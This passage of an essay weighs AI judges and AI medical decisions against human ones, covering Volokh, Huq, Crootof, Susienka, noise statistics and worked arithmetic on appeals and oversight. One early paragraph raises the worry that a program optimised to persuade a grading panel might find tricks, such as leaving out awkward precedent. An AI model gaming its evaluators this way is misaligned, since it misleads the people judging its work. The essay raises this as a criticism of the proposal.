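The panel members score each opinion by whether it persuades them. Volokh prefers this to asking whether the opinion is correct, because lawyers disagree about what is correct and often have no independent way to check. He points out that a reader persuaded by the opinion has already concluded that the result is right. His AI judge uses the same test. It writes the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible result, estimates how well each one would persuade the panel, and issues the one with the highest estimate.

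Testing a program's ability to find facts requires a different contest, because a false story can be very persuasive. The program and human judges watch recorded testimony from cases in which the organizers know what happened, perhaps because conclusive evidence turned up later. The program has to find the truth as often as the judges do.

Volokh would introduce AI judges gradually, much as a law firm reviews a junior lawyer's briefs for years, then makes the lawyer a partner and stops checking each one. Courts could let AI draft opinions for judges to review, then let it decide cases itself once the judges hardly ever change its drafts. Businesses could try AI judges first in private arbitration, where both sides consent. He thinks federal courts would need a constitutional amendment to use them.

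He argues that keeping a judge alongside a program that writes good drafts would bring back human prejudices, such as a liking for charming witnesses or for lawyers who gave money to the judge's election campaign. A program may have prejudices too, but courts could look for them by changing a defendant's race and running the case again.

Volokh also replies to people who want compassion from a judge that the panel can score compassion too. If the program wins, it has produced compassionate judgments even though it isn't compassionate itself. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) reports a lecture that year in which he found it hard to see why anyone should prefer judges "who are proven to produce a worse work product".

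The test is harder to accept because persuasiveness is an imperfect measure of quality. An opinion can persuade by leaving out an awkward precedent. Volokh trusts retired judges to notice, because they have spent decades resisting lawyers' tricks, but a program built to persuade them might find tricks that no lawyer has tried. A program that matches the average judge could also make the same mistake in every courtroom, whereas human judges make different mistakes and an appeal court may notice when they disagree. Volokh himself worries about hackers and about litigants who exploit glitches.

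### People who never reach a judge

Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, is more concerned with people who get no decision at all. In *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019), he argues that people want a fair and timely end to their dispute, and that judges and courtrooms are only one way of providing it. A tenant whose landlord has kept a $900 deposit gives up if a lawyer costs more than that and the court takes a year. The tenant's alternative to an AI decision is losing the money, so it makes little sense to reject AI because a careful human hearing would be better.

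Volokh expects cheap AI judges to help poor and middle-class litigants most. This is a strong reason to offer people an AI decision but a weaker reason to make them accept one, because a tenant who wants a quick decision can choose the AI while someone else waits for a human judge.

Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, adds an argument from predictability. He imagines a country in 2030 where elected legislators write the laws and a state language model called Judge.AI applies them. People can also ask the model for an advisory opinion. He thinks textualists, who want judges to follow the words of a law and leave policy to legislators, have to welcome this. The argument should also carry some weight with Tasioulas, who values the rule of law partly because it lets people plan. People can plan better if they can find out how the court would rule without waiting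 for a lawsuit.

### Noise and the asylum figures

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue in their book *Noise* (2021) that human judgment is inconsistent. Sibony's website gives examples of noise, such as two doctors who diagnose identical patients differently, or a judge whose decisions depend on the time of day.

Their starkest legal example is from American asylum cases, where one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, according to Marketplace's *When noise influences decision making* (2021). Kahneman calls this disparity "a scandal" in Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*. The court assigned cases at random, so the second judge can't simply have had more deserving applicants.

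If both judges decided the same 100 cases at those rates, they would disagree in at least 83 of them. Assuming every case has one right answer, one judge would be wrong each time they disagreed, so at least 83 of their 200 decisions would be mistakes. We can work this out without knowing who deserved asylum.

Large gaps between judges also appear outside Miami. The slides for *Machine Prediction of Appeal Success in US Asylum Courts* give rates of 90.6% and 2.9% for two judges in San Francisco. Using only what was known when a case opened, a program predicted the decision with 78% accuracy. Always guessing "refused" would have been right about 65% of the time, because judges granted only about 35% of requests. Some of the program's improvement over that may reflect legitimate differences between cases, since some countries are more dangerous than others. Judges were also more lenient in good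 weather, which is harder to defend.

A program that is more consistent than human judges can still make worse decisions if its bias is large enough. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use a standard formula in which the average squared error equals the square of the bias (the average error) plus the square of the noise (the spread of the errors). Suppose the right sentence is five years, and two judges give three and seven. Their bias is zero and their noise is two, so their average squared error is 4. A program that always gives six years has a bias of one and no noise, so its average squared error is 1. A program that always gives eight years also has no noise, but its bias is three, so its average squared error is 9. Programs can also be noisy, since a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs.

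### Huq's search for a justification

In his 2020 article *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq considers possible justifications for such a right and finds none sufficient. He focuses on decisions that governments make in large numbers and have plenty of past data about, such as those on welfare and bail. People design and train the AI systems used for these decisions, so a human is always involved in a loose sense. Huq therefore takes the right to mean that a human looks at the case after the machine has classified the person.

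Huq considers four possible grounds for the right, beginning with accuracy across the population. Where both can do the task, he thinks machines usually make fewer mistakes than humans, so the right usually wouldn't protect people from mistakes. He cites a study of domestic-violence defendants, which estimated that using an algorithm to choose whom to release could cut repeat offending among them from 20% to 10%. He also points out that American law guarantees a process with an acceptable error rate, which a machine could provide, rather than a correct decision in every case. Some innocent people still go to prison, for example, even though guilt must be proved beyond a reasonable doubt.

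A right to a human decision might rest on people's interest in taking part, whatever the result. Huq replies that dignity may favor the machine, since a welfare claimant may find it humiliating to lay out their failings before a hurried official, who may simply dislike them. He adds that a hope for mercy can't support a right, because nobody is entitled to mercy. He suspects that what remains is "little more than an aesthetic preference". This doesn't adequately answer Tasioulas, because Huq sets aside appeals to autonomy and dignity only when no fuller theory gives them content, and Tasioulas's later chapter tries to supply that theory.

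People also want to give reasons, because they may have information the machine lacks. Huq takes an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman. She lost her chance of federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into it and found the mistake. Huq accepts that this was troubling but argues that human review also introduces mistakes. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which he regards as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled.

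He adds that many rules allow only a fixed list of facts, so that anything new the person says is irrelevant. This doesn't answer Taylor's complaint that the machine had the listed facts wrong.

The third ground is individual treatment. A risk score rates a person by what similar people did, which seems unfair. Huq replies that every prediction depends on generalizations, including a human judge's, and that a machine can also consider evidence about the individual. He makes a partial exception for findings about the past. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner guesses from the odds that it is blue now, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. If the screen had been red, the friend would have noticed, but the owner would still have guessed blue. Punishment based on the odds likewise doesn't depend on what people did, so it gives them little reason to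 behave. This is a good objection to convicting someone by statistics, but it doesn't apply to bail or parole decisions, which require predictions.

Finally, automated decisions may have side effects on everyone else. Because they are cheap, a government may make more of them, which worries Huq particularly in the case of armed drones. They also give more power to whoever holds the data, and the law may stop developing if no judge revises it. Huq takes these dangers seriously but doubts that individuals can fix them by each demanding a human decision. Regular audits or direct limits on powerful organizations seem more promising to him.

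Huq was not, however, advocating AI judges. He thought machines were unsuited to decisions with an ethical component and would remain so for the foreseeable future, and he noted that many trials involve such decisions. Language models that can argue about ethics have weakened the technical part of this claim. Still, his article supports automating bail predictions far more than automating sentencing.

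### A right to a well-calibrated decision

Huq thinks Catherine Taylor deserved a better machine. He tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, meaning one from a system that doesn't rely on flawed training data, meets the industry's usual standards, and respects due process, privacy and equality.

In statistics, calibration means something narrower, the match between predicted probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Suppose a program gives each of 200 defendants a 20% or a 60% chance of reoffending, and the court detains those who score 60%. Suppose also that we can check the scores because we know what all 200 would have done if released.

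| Group | Score | People | Would reoffend | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| A | 20% | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 60% | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| B | 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |

The program is perfectly calibrated because, in both groups, 60% of people with the high score and 20% of those with the low score would reoffend. But among people who would not reoffend, the court detains 20 of the 60 in group A (33%) and 8 of the 72 in group B (11%), so those in group A are three times as likely to be jailed. Since group A reoffends more overall, if these rates were made equal, the program would generally no longer be calibrated. Huq discusses this conflict and concludes that it is a fairness problem human judges share.

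Calibration alone doesn't make a program useful. A program that gave all 200 people a 34% chance of reoffending would be perfectly calibrated overall, because 68 of them would reoffend, but it wouldn't help the judge decide whom to release. The argument therefore depends mostly on the broader version of the right.

In a shorter essay for Psyche, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq proposes enforcing the right through compulsory audits or an ombudsman. His example is MiDAS, which Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. Between 2013 and 2015, its algorithm flagged 40,195 claims, and about 85% of the accusations were false. The state's revenue from penalties and similar charges rose from $3 million to $69 million. An audit could have caught the errors early, which would have protected people who never thought of appealing.

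MiDAS is a poor example for skeptics of human review, though. When people worked with the system, the rate of false accusations fell to about 44%. They may have seen different claims from those the system handled alone, so we can't credit them with the whole improvement, but they don't seem to have made matters worse.

### When appeals add mistakes

Huq argues that letting people appeal to a human can increase the number of mistakes. Alongside Catherine Taylor, who was harmed by a machine's error, he imagines an Elizabeth Taylor, whose refusal was correct. Elizabeth can appeal too, and she may be richer, better educated and less scrupulous than Catherine, which could help her get the correct decision overturned.

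Suppose a program refuses 2,000 claims for a benefit, and 200 of the refusals are wrong. Human reviewers decide 85% of appeals correctly, whether the refusal was right or wrong. The number of wrong decisions that remain after the appeals then depends on who appeals.

| | The wronged seldom appeal | The wronged often appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 20 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
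| Rightly refused people who appeal | 360 of 1,800 | 180 of 1,800 |
| Mistakes corrected | 17 | 102 |
| New mistakes | 54 | 27 |
| Wrong decisions after appeals | 237 | 125 |

Appeals raise the number of wrong decisions from 200 to 237 in the first case and lower it from 200 to 125 in the second. In general, appeals reduce wrong decisions if the share of appellants who were wronged is larger than the reviewers' error rate, which is 15% here. That share is about 5% in the first case and 40% in the second.

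Figures from Medicare Advantage give little support to the idea that most appeals come from Elizabeth Taylors. Patients win more than 80% of their appeals against refusals. If reviewers are equally accurate on both kinds of appeal and do better than chance, appeals can't add mistakes overall while most of them succeed. This reasoning fails if reviewers favor patients, which they might. The larger problem in Medicare Advantage seems to be that so few people appeal.

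Counting mistakes also treats them all as equally bad. In the first case, appeals correct 17 wrongful refusals but cause 54 wrongful approvals. That is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than about three times as harmful as a wrongful approval, which it could easily be for a patient who can't walk. Huq is right that wrongful approvals do harm too. Money for an undeserving claimant may come from a needy one, and a defendant released by mistake may hurt someone.

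Huq's remedy, an audit, improves the program for later applicants but still leaves Catherine Taylor without her apartment. He says that a mistake doesn't by itself show that anyone wronged her, just as courts accept that some criminal trials will end in wrongful convictions. But courts also let convicted people appeal.

### A duty to automate

If the better decision-maker should decide, it may be wrong to keep leaving a decision to a person when AI would make it better. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, argues for a right to demand AI, and a duty to use it, where it outperforms people. Lawmakers usually insist more firmly on a human decision-maker as the stakes rise. She thinks this is backwards when the machine is safer, because high stakes also make human mistakes more harmful. She also thinks the law should sometimes forbid people to intervene.

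Aviation rules already require autopilot where airliners fly only 1,000 feet above one another. Lobel wants lawmakers to compare people and machines on performance, access, explainability, how easily anyone can trace a failure, prospects for improvement, and liability. She would consider job losses separately, because they have no bearing on whether a truck drives safely.

The duty is most convincing where everyone agrees on the goal. One of her examples is clearing old criminal records. If the law already defines who qualifies, there seems to be little reason to make each person apply and wait for an official. She also includes criminal justice, where she says the evidence shows that programs such as COMPAS reduce racial bias overall. Even if she is right, the duty is less convincing there because people disagree about what a sentence is for.

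Woods, in *Robophobia*, thinks prejudice against machines explains much of the resistance to letting them decide. Patients choose human doctors even after hearing that the computer is more effective. Arizona's governor shut down Uber's self-driving test program after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, though thousands of people die on the state's roads over a few years without much notice. Woods would always compare a machine with the alternative, because a bail algorithm will make mistakes but so will the judge it replaces.

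Woods also denies that a preference for humans is purely private. A litigant who insists on a slower and less fair judge makes other people wait and pay, whereas a patient who picks a worse surgeon mostly bears the risk alone. He would therefore consider making machines the default, so that anyone who wants a human in a job has to make the case for one. Where people make a good system worse by interfering, he would consider banning them from the decision.

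Woods goes further than arguing that the better decision-maker should decide. He would sometimes accept a machine that is worse than a person if it is likely to improve quickly. A self-driving car that is 20% worse today might save many lives later. But people would be harmed in the meantime, and a patient refused care by a program that is still learning gets no share of the later benefit. Woods recognizes that some groups have too often been experimented on without benefiting, and he thinks it reasonable to distrust companies that profit from people's dependence on their machines.

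*A Right to a Better Decision*, by the law professor Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, is more moderate. He reads Huq as supporting a right to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it, and expects that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. He notes that eBay settles disputes between buyers and sellers automatically, and that customers who have used the system are more likely to return than those who never had a dispute. People waiting years for a government decision might also welcome automated decisions.

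Coglianese's standard for a better decision-maker includes due process, privacy and equality as well as accuracy. This makes his position easier to accept, but it also brings back the disagreement with Tasioulas, who could say that a judge's decision is better because the judge is answerable for it.

### What the comparison leaves out

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi call the case for machines the "Awful Human Argument". They agree that people often decide badly, but object that machines decide differently, so the two can't be compared as worse and better versions of the same thing.

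A university could make its admissions very consistent by looking only at grades and test scores, but it would then neglect what those numbers don't measure, such as an applicant's unusual experience and the balance of the class as a whole. In sentencing, Solove and Matsumi fear that courts will argue about how accurately a program predicts reoffending and forget to ask how much reoffending should matter. The prediction is also hard to check, because whether someone reoffends depends partly on the sentence, including who they meet in prison and whether they get any training there.

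Part of this has become outdated since 2024. Solove and Matsumi assume that a machine needs facts in a form it can count, but a language model can read a therapist's notes or an applicant's essay. The question of how much each fact should matter remains. Volokh could let his panel members settle it by rewarding whatever they think a good sentence should achieve. But a panel that believes in deterrence might then choose a different program than a panel that believes in rehabilitation, and each would call its own choice the better judge.

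Solove and Matsumi see some good in human inconsistency, because a biased manager harms the applicants to one office, while a biased hiring program can reject the same kind of person everywhere. Their warning about scale is fair, but it would be little comfort to an asylum seeker who was assigned the judge with the 5% rate. A bias that appears everywhere is also easier to find and correct in one place, if somebody looks for it.

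Tasioulas's point that several sentences may be acceptable limits the argument from noise more precisely. If any sentence from three to five years is acceptable, a program that always gave four would have some value because it would treat defendants more equally, but it would correct a mistake only when it replaced a sentence outside that range, such as nine years.

This objection does little to weaken the evidence from the asylum figures. Judges can reasonably disagree about whether an applicant has good reason to fear persecution, but hardly in 83 cases out of 100. Sentencing is harder to assess, because someone has to decide which sentences are acceptable before anyone can say how much of the variation between judges is error. A program's record of accurate predictions doesn't help with that decision.

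## The argument for AI that advises and a human who decides

Solove and Matsumi object to ranking people against machines because the two decide in different ways. That difference is also the best reason to use both, since each could catch some of the other's mistakes. For example, a tired radiologist and a program trained on few images from older scanners will tend to make mistakes on different patients. Supporters of augmentation hope to get much of the machine's accuracy while a person still makes the decision.

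### What the human adds

The law professor Crootof (2019), in *“Cyborg Justice” and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, gives the example of chess, where teams of a person and a program have beaten both people and programs playing alone. Her source dates from 2014, and chess programs have become much stronger since, so a human partner may no longer help.

People can also notice what the data leave out. Crootof describes an experiment in which programmers automated the enforcement of speed limits. Programmers who had to follow the letter of the law wrote software that issued 498 tickets on average, while those who had to follow its intent wrote software that issued an average of 1.5 for the same driving. The programmers had to decide whether four miles an hour over the limit deserves a ticket before they knew anything about the driver, whereas a judge can decide after hearing why the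 driver was speeding.

Crootof concluded that AI lacks the common sense to depart from its instructions in an unusual case. That is much less true of today's language models, which can explain why a small excess might not matter. But a model can still consider only what somebody has given it. A physical therapist who watches a patient fail to stand up knows something that may not be in the file yet. An overseer who reads only the file lacks that knowledge too.

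When AI advises and a human decides, the affected person also has someone to address. The judge remains answerable for the particular ruling, and Tasioulas thinks an AI system's designers can't replace that answerability. Village Magazine reports that some judges consider a human judge vital to closure in certain cases, and that one group described a catharsis that helps the losing side understand why it lost.

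Finally, if AI only advises, the existing ways of holding decision-makers accountable still apply. Doctors owe their patients a duty of care and can lose their licenses, and litigants can appeal judges' decisions. Nobody has to create new ways to hold software accountable. The drawback is that the doctor or judge may take the blame for the AI's mistakes.

### What doctors and judges have said

The American Medical Association, a national doctors' organization, uses terminology that reflects this idea. In 2018 its delegates adopted the recommendations of a report that preferred the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", according to O'Reilly's *Health care AI holds promise, but physicians’ perspective needed*. Medical Xpress' *New policy recommends AI tech should augment physician decision-making, not replace it* (2024) reports that the American College of Physicians,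 which represents internists, likewise holds that AI should not replace physicians' decisions.

The AMA became more specific in June 2026. Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that its delegates want laws requiring autonomous tools for diagnosis or prescribing to work at the direction of the treating physician. In insurance, the AMA wants a physician to make the final decision and insurers to disclose the clinical logic, evidence and version history of any tool they use when refusing coverage. With the version history, a family like Gene Lokken's could find out whether the program had changed between the day the insurer approved his care and the day it stopped paying.

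The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) calls for a "physician-in-the-loop". A licensed physician must review every AI output, and keep final authority over it, before it affects a patient's care. This is stricter than "human in the loop" because the reviewer must be a physician and the review must come first. However, the statement also allows AI to perform some well-defined tasks independently as long as humans remain accountable. It is hard to see how AI can perform a task independently if a physician must review every output, and the association doesn't explain which rule takes precedence.

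The association also says that patients should be able to refuse AI and ask for a purely human assessment where feasible. This goes further than augmentation, because the physician then works without the AI's advice. If that advice is good, the patient may get worse care.

The AMA's position may be shifting. In August 2026, its chief executive, John Whyte, said physicians "have to be in the loop", according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). The framework the AMA published that month, summarized in its *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine*, lists clinical judgment and human connection among physicians' enduring responsibilities. But by October, the organization was saying that AI agents must earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce's *AMA* (2026) in Becker's Hospital Review. If AI can earn authority this way, the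 objection to giving it authority now is that the evidence is missing, which could change.

Doctors' organizations have an obvious interest in keeping doctors necessary, so their agreement tells us little about whether patients do better this way.

Judges are also attached to their role, though some are warier of the compromise. Stern finds that courts in most countries want AI to make them quicker and more accessible, but believe it should not replace judges, at least for now. One English appeal judge asked ChatGPT to summarize an area of law, checked the summary and put it in his judgment. Singapore's courts are considering AI that would give parties an early indication of the likely result in some high-volume cases. Stern warns of "technology creep", in which courts accept each tool as mere support, but a summary or risk score can change the result while everyone still says AI plays no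 part in judging.

Ober and Tasioulas prefer that courts use AI judges mainly as tools, for the sake of human judges as well as litigants. They think people flourish by exercising their capacity to reason, including at work, so AI should extend that capacity rather than systematically replace it. A litigant might object that courts don't exist to give judges fulfilling work. In his earlier chapter, Tasioulas called combining human judges with AI a fallback worth exploring, but he left to others the practical details, which largely determine whether the human still decides.

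### Four working designs

When AI is the second reader of a scan, a radiologist first examines the scan and records a finding. The program then analyzes the same scan without using that finding. If they agree, the finding stands; otherwise, the radiologist looks again or a colleague decides. Suppose the radiologist and the program each miss 20 of 100 cancers. If their misses are unrelated, they will have only about four misses in common. If the same cancers are hard for both, they could miss the same 20, and the second reading would add nothing. The radiologist has to go first because someone who has already seen the program's answer isn't giving an independent opinion.

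When a judge edits an AI draft, the system goes through the file, prepares an analysis and writes a judgment before the judge checks, changes and signs it. China's Phoenix platform works roughly like this, and Stern cites a report that it raised efficiency by nearly 40%. The judges in Village Magazine's report would probably be uneasy about that gain, because they regard writing a judgment as part of the reasoning, not as clerical work. A judge who tries to write down why a tenant should lose may discover that the argument doesn't work, and a fluent draft makes that discovery less likely. A court could keep some of the benefit of writing by having judges record a provisional result and their main reasons before they open the draft.

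In triage, the system sorts the cases, handles the clear ones and sends the doubtful ones to a person. This is augmentation only for the doubtful cases, because AI decides the others unless someone confirms the result. It also depends on the system identifying doubtful cases correctly, because nobody will catch its mistakes in the cases it treats as clear. Brazil's Federal Supreme Court uses a system called VICTOR to help filter appeals, which the court may hear only if they raise issues that matter beyond the parties. Stern points out that filtering affects whether a litigant gets a hearing, even though it may look administrative. Brazilian law doesn't allow an appeal against the court's refusal to hear a case, so a sorting error that gets past the judges would be hard to undo.

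The last design lets AI approve requests but lets only a human refuse them. The system compares a request for nursing care with the coverage rules, and if the patient qualifies, it sends the approval immediately. Otherwise a physician reads the full record and decides. Most patients would get a faster answer this way. The AMA's policies point in this direction. Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage* reports that the AMA opposes autonomous AI as a substitute for physician review.

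Letting AI approve requests but leaving refusals to a human works only where approving one person doesn't mean refusing another. If AI gives the last intensive care bed to one patient, it has in effect refused everyone else who needs it. In a dispute between a landlord and a tenant, a ruling for either is also a ruling against the other. The rule would fit bail better, where AI could release defendants but only a judge could detain them, though a wrongful release can also hurt someone.

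### When a human check helps

A human overseer can correct the AI's mistakes but can also overrule it when it is right. Oversight improves the results only if the overseer corrects more errors than they introduce.

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 cases and an overseer reviews all of them, correcting half of the AI's errors but wrongly changing 5% of its correct outputs. If these invented rates stay the same as the AI improves, the overseer will correct fewer errors and introduce more.

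| Errors by the AI alone | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Errors after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 40 | 20 | 48 | 68 |
| 20 | 10 | 49 | 59 |

As the AI improves, the same overseer, performing just as well, goes from preventing 60 errors to adding 39, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more correct outputs to change wrongly.

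Let *e* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of its errors that the overseer corrects, and *s* the share of its correct outputs that the overseer spoils. The check helps when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*,

which is the same as *e* > *s* / (*c* + *s*). With *c* at 50% and *s* at 5%, the break-even point is an AI error rate of about 9%. Another way to put it is that when the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, the overseer must be more than four times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. When the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, the overseer must be more than 49 times as likely.

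An overseer could manage this by intervening less often. If the overseer still caught half of the 20 errors but spoiled only 0.5% of the correct outputs, about 15 errors would remain, 10 missed and about 5 introduced. But the errors a very good system still makes may be ones that people also find hard to spot, and a doctor who rarely finds a mistake may stop looking. Experiments can measure how many errors real overseers catch and how many correct outputs they spoil.

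Which cases the overseer reviews also matters. Suppose the AI that makes 40 errors marks 100 cases as doubtful, including 20 that it got wrong. If the overseer reviews only those 100, they catch ten errors and wrongly overrule four of the 80 correct outputs. That leaves 34 errors, compared with 40 if nobody checks and 68 if the overseer checks everything. Triage can therefore keep human review useful long after the AI has become accurate enough that reviewing every case adds errors. However, the other 900 people get no human decision, so anyone who thinks each of them has a right to one can't accept triage just because it produces the fewest errors.

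As with appeals, the result also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. With 40 initial errors, checking every case would still be worthwhile if each error caught were more than 2.4 times as harmful as each error added. This is an argument for letting AI approve cases but allowing only a human to refuse them. The physician then sees only the cases the AI would not approve, so every error caught is a wrongful refusal, which is often the more harmful kind, and every error added is a wrongful approval.

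This arithmetic is behind a dispute that Axios reported in August 2026. Former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel and his co-authors argued in an opinion piece in the medical journal JAMA that AI is or soon will be better than doctors at cognitive medical tasks such as diagnosis and choosing treatment, and that keeping humans in the loop may make results worse. They expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for some of this work by 2030. They add that doctors who rely on AI may lose their skills, which in the formula would lower *c* as *e* fell.

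Whyte replied that medicine, which he called an art, involves more than performing diagnostic tests. It does, but that doesn't show that a doctor should be able to overrule a program's diagnosis. A hospital could let the program make the diagnosis, then have a doctor explain it and discuss what the patient wants to do. To defend the doctor's veto over the diagnosis, Whyte would need evidence that doctors correct more errors than they introduce when they overrule the program, or a reason to value their decision even if they don't.

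### The faults of both, and a law that stops moving

Crootof raises a different worry, that hybrid systems may "magnify the drawbacks of both" humans and machines. Some judges will trust the program too much and sign whatever it recommends (automation bias), while others will ignore good advice. If one judge follows a risk score and another disregards it, similar defendants may get even less consistent sentences than before, although reformers introduced the score to reduce that inconsistency.

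Judges could learn when to trust the program by seeing its mistakes, but in court each mistake harms a litigant. Judges may also agree with the program to protect themselves, regardless of its quality, if critics pay more attention to a judge who released a "high-risk" defendant against its advice.

Her larger concern is what she calls technological–legal lock-in. Common law, which judges develop through their decisions, changes gradually. One judge reads a precedent a little more generously, another builds on that reading, and after some decades the rule is different. A program interrupts this process because its makers choose one reading of the law, or train it on past decisions, and it then applies the result in every court. A judge who corrects its draft changes only that case, and the next judge gets a draft based on the same reading. Replacing the program takes money and political agreement,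 and after a few years people may forget that its reading was a choice.

A human in the loop may not prevent this, because people usually think overrides are for exceptional cases. Crootof gives the example of American cocaine laws, which punished crack and powder cocaine very differently. If such a rule is unfair, it produces unfair sentences in ordinary cases, and a judge who steps in only when a case looks unusual would leave those sentences in place.

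Crootof largely agrees with the obvious reply that the design can be changed. She wrote in 2019 that these systems had not yet taken a fixed form, and she wanted courts to act before they did. Courts could require regular retraining, give each program an expiry date and set aside money for its replacement. She also accepts that lock-in is sometimes desirable, since a society may want to make certain protections hard to erode, as it does with a constitution.

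Language models make this technically easier, because a court can give a model yesterday's precedent and have it draft accordingly today, without rewriting the program. But the same flexibility means a supplier's update could change the drafts in every courtroom overnight, without any judge or legislature having decided to change the law. The AMA's policy on insurers addresses a similar problem. It calls for an audit at least once a year and another whenever the model, its training data or the relevant clinical guidelines change materially. Courts could adopt the same rule.

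Courts could also borrow an idea from the World Medical Association, which wants hospitals to track how AI recommendations relate to doctors' final decisions. If a court kept such a record and found that judges across the country were deleting the same paragraph from the program's drafts, it would have good reason to think that the program had not kept up with changes in the law.

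## Whether a human decision matters when the machine would decide as well

A judge and an AI system each sentence a man to six years in prison for robbery. The men have similar records, committed similar robberies and pleaded guilty, and the written reasons for their sentences are identical. Volokh would say that the man sentenced by the AI has lost nothing, because a panel of experts would have no reason to prefer either judgment. Tasioulas would say that he has lost a judge who is answerable for the sentence and who shares his human condition. Better AI can't settle this disagreement, because the example already assumes that the AI decides as well as the judge.

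### Bearing the moral weight

The philosopher Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that in some cases an AI decision "would itself be an injustice" even if human experts agreed with it. She starts from recognition respect, a term she takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. People are entitled to this respect simply because they are human moral agents, so even a robber whom no one admires has a claim to it. Susienka thinks an unbiased AI court would fail defendants even if it treated them all alike, because no judge would have seen any of them as an equal in a vulnerable position.

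To show this respect, a person has to bear the moral weight of the decision by adopting the judgment as their own and applying it to this individual, knowing what it will do to the individual's life. Susienka expects this to be hard even when the decision is right, and she would worry about a judge who felt nothing when sentencing someone to life in prison. An employee who reads out an AI system's conclusion hasn't borne this weight. Susienka thinks the AI can't bear it either, because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and isn't vulnerable in the way people are.

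A doctor also has a special duty to care for their own patients, and a judge has a special duty to treat the defendants in their courtroom with justice and respect. If AI takes over the decision, the doctor or judge stops doing something they owed to that patient or defendant. Susienka thinks this would matter even if AI could bear moral weight, because the AI would still lack the obligations that people have to one another. This step is weaker than the rest of the argument, because patients often change doctors, and the new doctor takes on the old one's duties. If an AI system were a moral agent, it isn't obvious why a hospital couldn't give it those duties too.

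Susienka also thinks that people damage their own dignity when they hand these decisions over to AI. She follows the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that democracy breaks down when people lose their sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. A judge who has to impose a harsh mandatory sentence week after week has reason to ask whether the law is right. If AI imposes it, nobody has to ask, and citizens may come to feel they have nothing to contribute. This is a good reason for a society to keep human judges, but it gives less support to the man serving six years who wants a human judge, because his claim can't rest on how judging benefits the judge.

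Her argument is separate from the usual worry about a responsibility gap, in which an automated system causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible. Suppose the company behind the AI court names a director who will answer for every mistake and pay generous compensation. The director has nothing to answer for in the robber's case, because six years was the correct sentence. According to Susienka, the robber has still been denied something, because nobody took responsibility for imposing the sentence on him.

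Suppose that a clerk mixes up the files and the second man goes to prison believing that a judge sentenced him. He feels as respected as the first man does. Susienka presumably has to say that he is mistaken and has still been wronged, much as a secret affair wrongs a husband who never finds out. Many people would accept that, but a loss that its victim can't notice is hard to weigh against an extra year in prison.

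### Officials who never think about the case

If the allegations against Cigna are true, its doctors refused claims too quickly to know how a refusal would affect any patient's life, so by Susienka's standard they bore none of the weight of those decisions.

She could reply that the doctors at least had a duty and neglected it, so their patients have somebody to reproach. That has some value, but it is accountability after the fact, which she says is not her main concern. Her argument therefore supports a right to a decision that a person has thought about, and hurried officials can violate that right as easily as software can. In the abstract of her University of Oxford talk, the philosopher Linda Eggert warned that justifying a right to a human decision may give us "considerably more than we bargained for". Like Tasioulas's version, a right based on recognition seems to require a person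 with enough time to think about the case.

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Adam-Prassl (2026) is harsher about the version of the right already in European data protection law. He considers several purposes it might serve, including accurate decisions and individual dignity, and concludes that it has failed at all of them. He wants the law to stop relying only on humans in the loop and to support human agency by other means.

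Susienka's standard also allows more use of AI than her conclusion suggests. A judge could read an AI system's proposal for a six-year sentence, hear the defendant, spend an afternoon deciding whether she can stand behind the sentence, and then adopt it. The judge would seem to have borne the weight of the decision, even though the AI proposed it. Susienka doubts that this would happen often, because overseers feel pressure to go along with the system and institutions adopt AI to save time. Those doubts are about how people would behave, so evidence could confirm or remove them.

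### From diagnosis to refusal of care

In his 2022 essay, Tasioulas contrasts cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. He suggests that accuracy may be all that matters in diagnosing cancer, and that it makes little difference whether a person or a program does it. But using a robot judge, he argues, would sacrifice something important even if its sentences were less biased and more consistent than a human's, because fellow citizens would no longer be dealing with one another.

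He calls the contrast intuitive and doesn't fully explain it. One plausible explanation is that patients have more power than defendants. A diagnosis is a claim about the patient's body, which the patient can ignore or check with a second opinion, whereas a criminal sentence is something the state does to a person who can't refuse. If this is right, we should ask how much say the patient has in each medical decision.

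Patients have the most say over treatment, since a competent adult can refuse it. But even with consent, the program's advice isn't neutral, because someone has to decide how likely a disease must be before anyone acts on it. Suppose a program accurately puts the chance of cancer at 10%. A patient who thinks a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy should have the biopsy, because their threshold for acting is 1 in 20, or 5%. A patient who thinks it is only four times as bad should wait, because their threshold is 1 in 5, or 20%.

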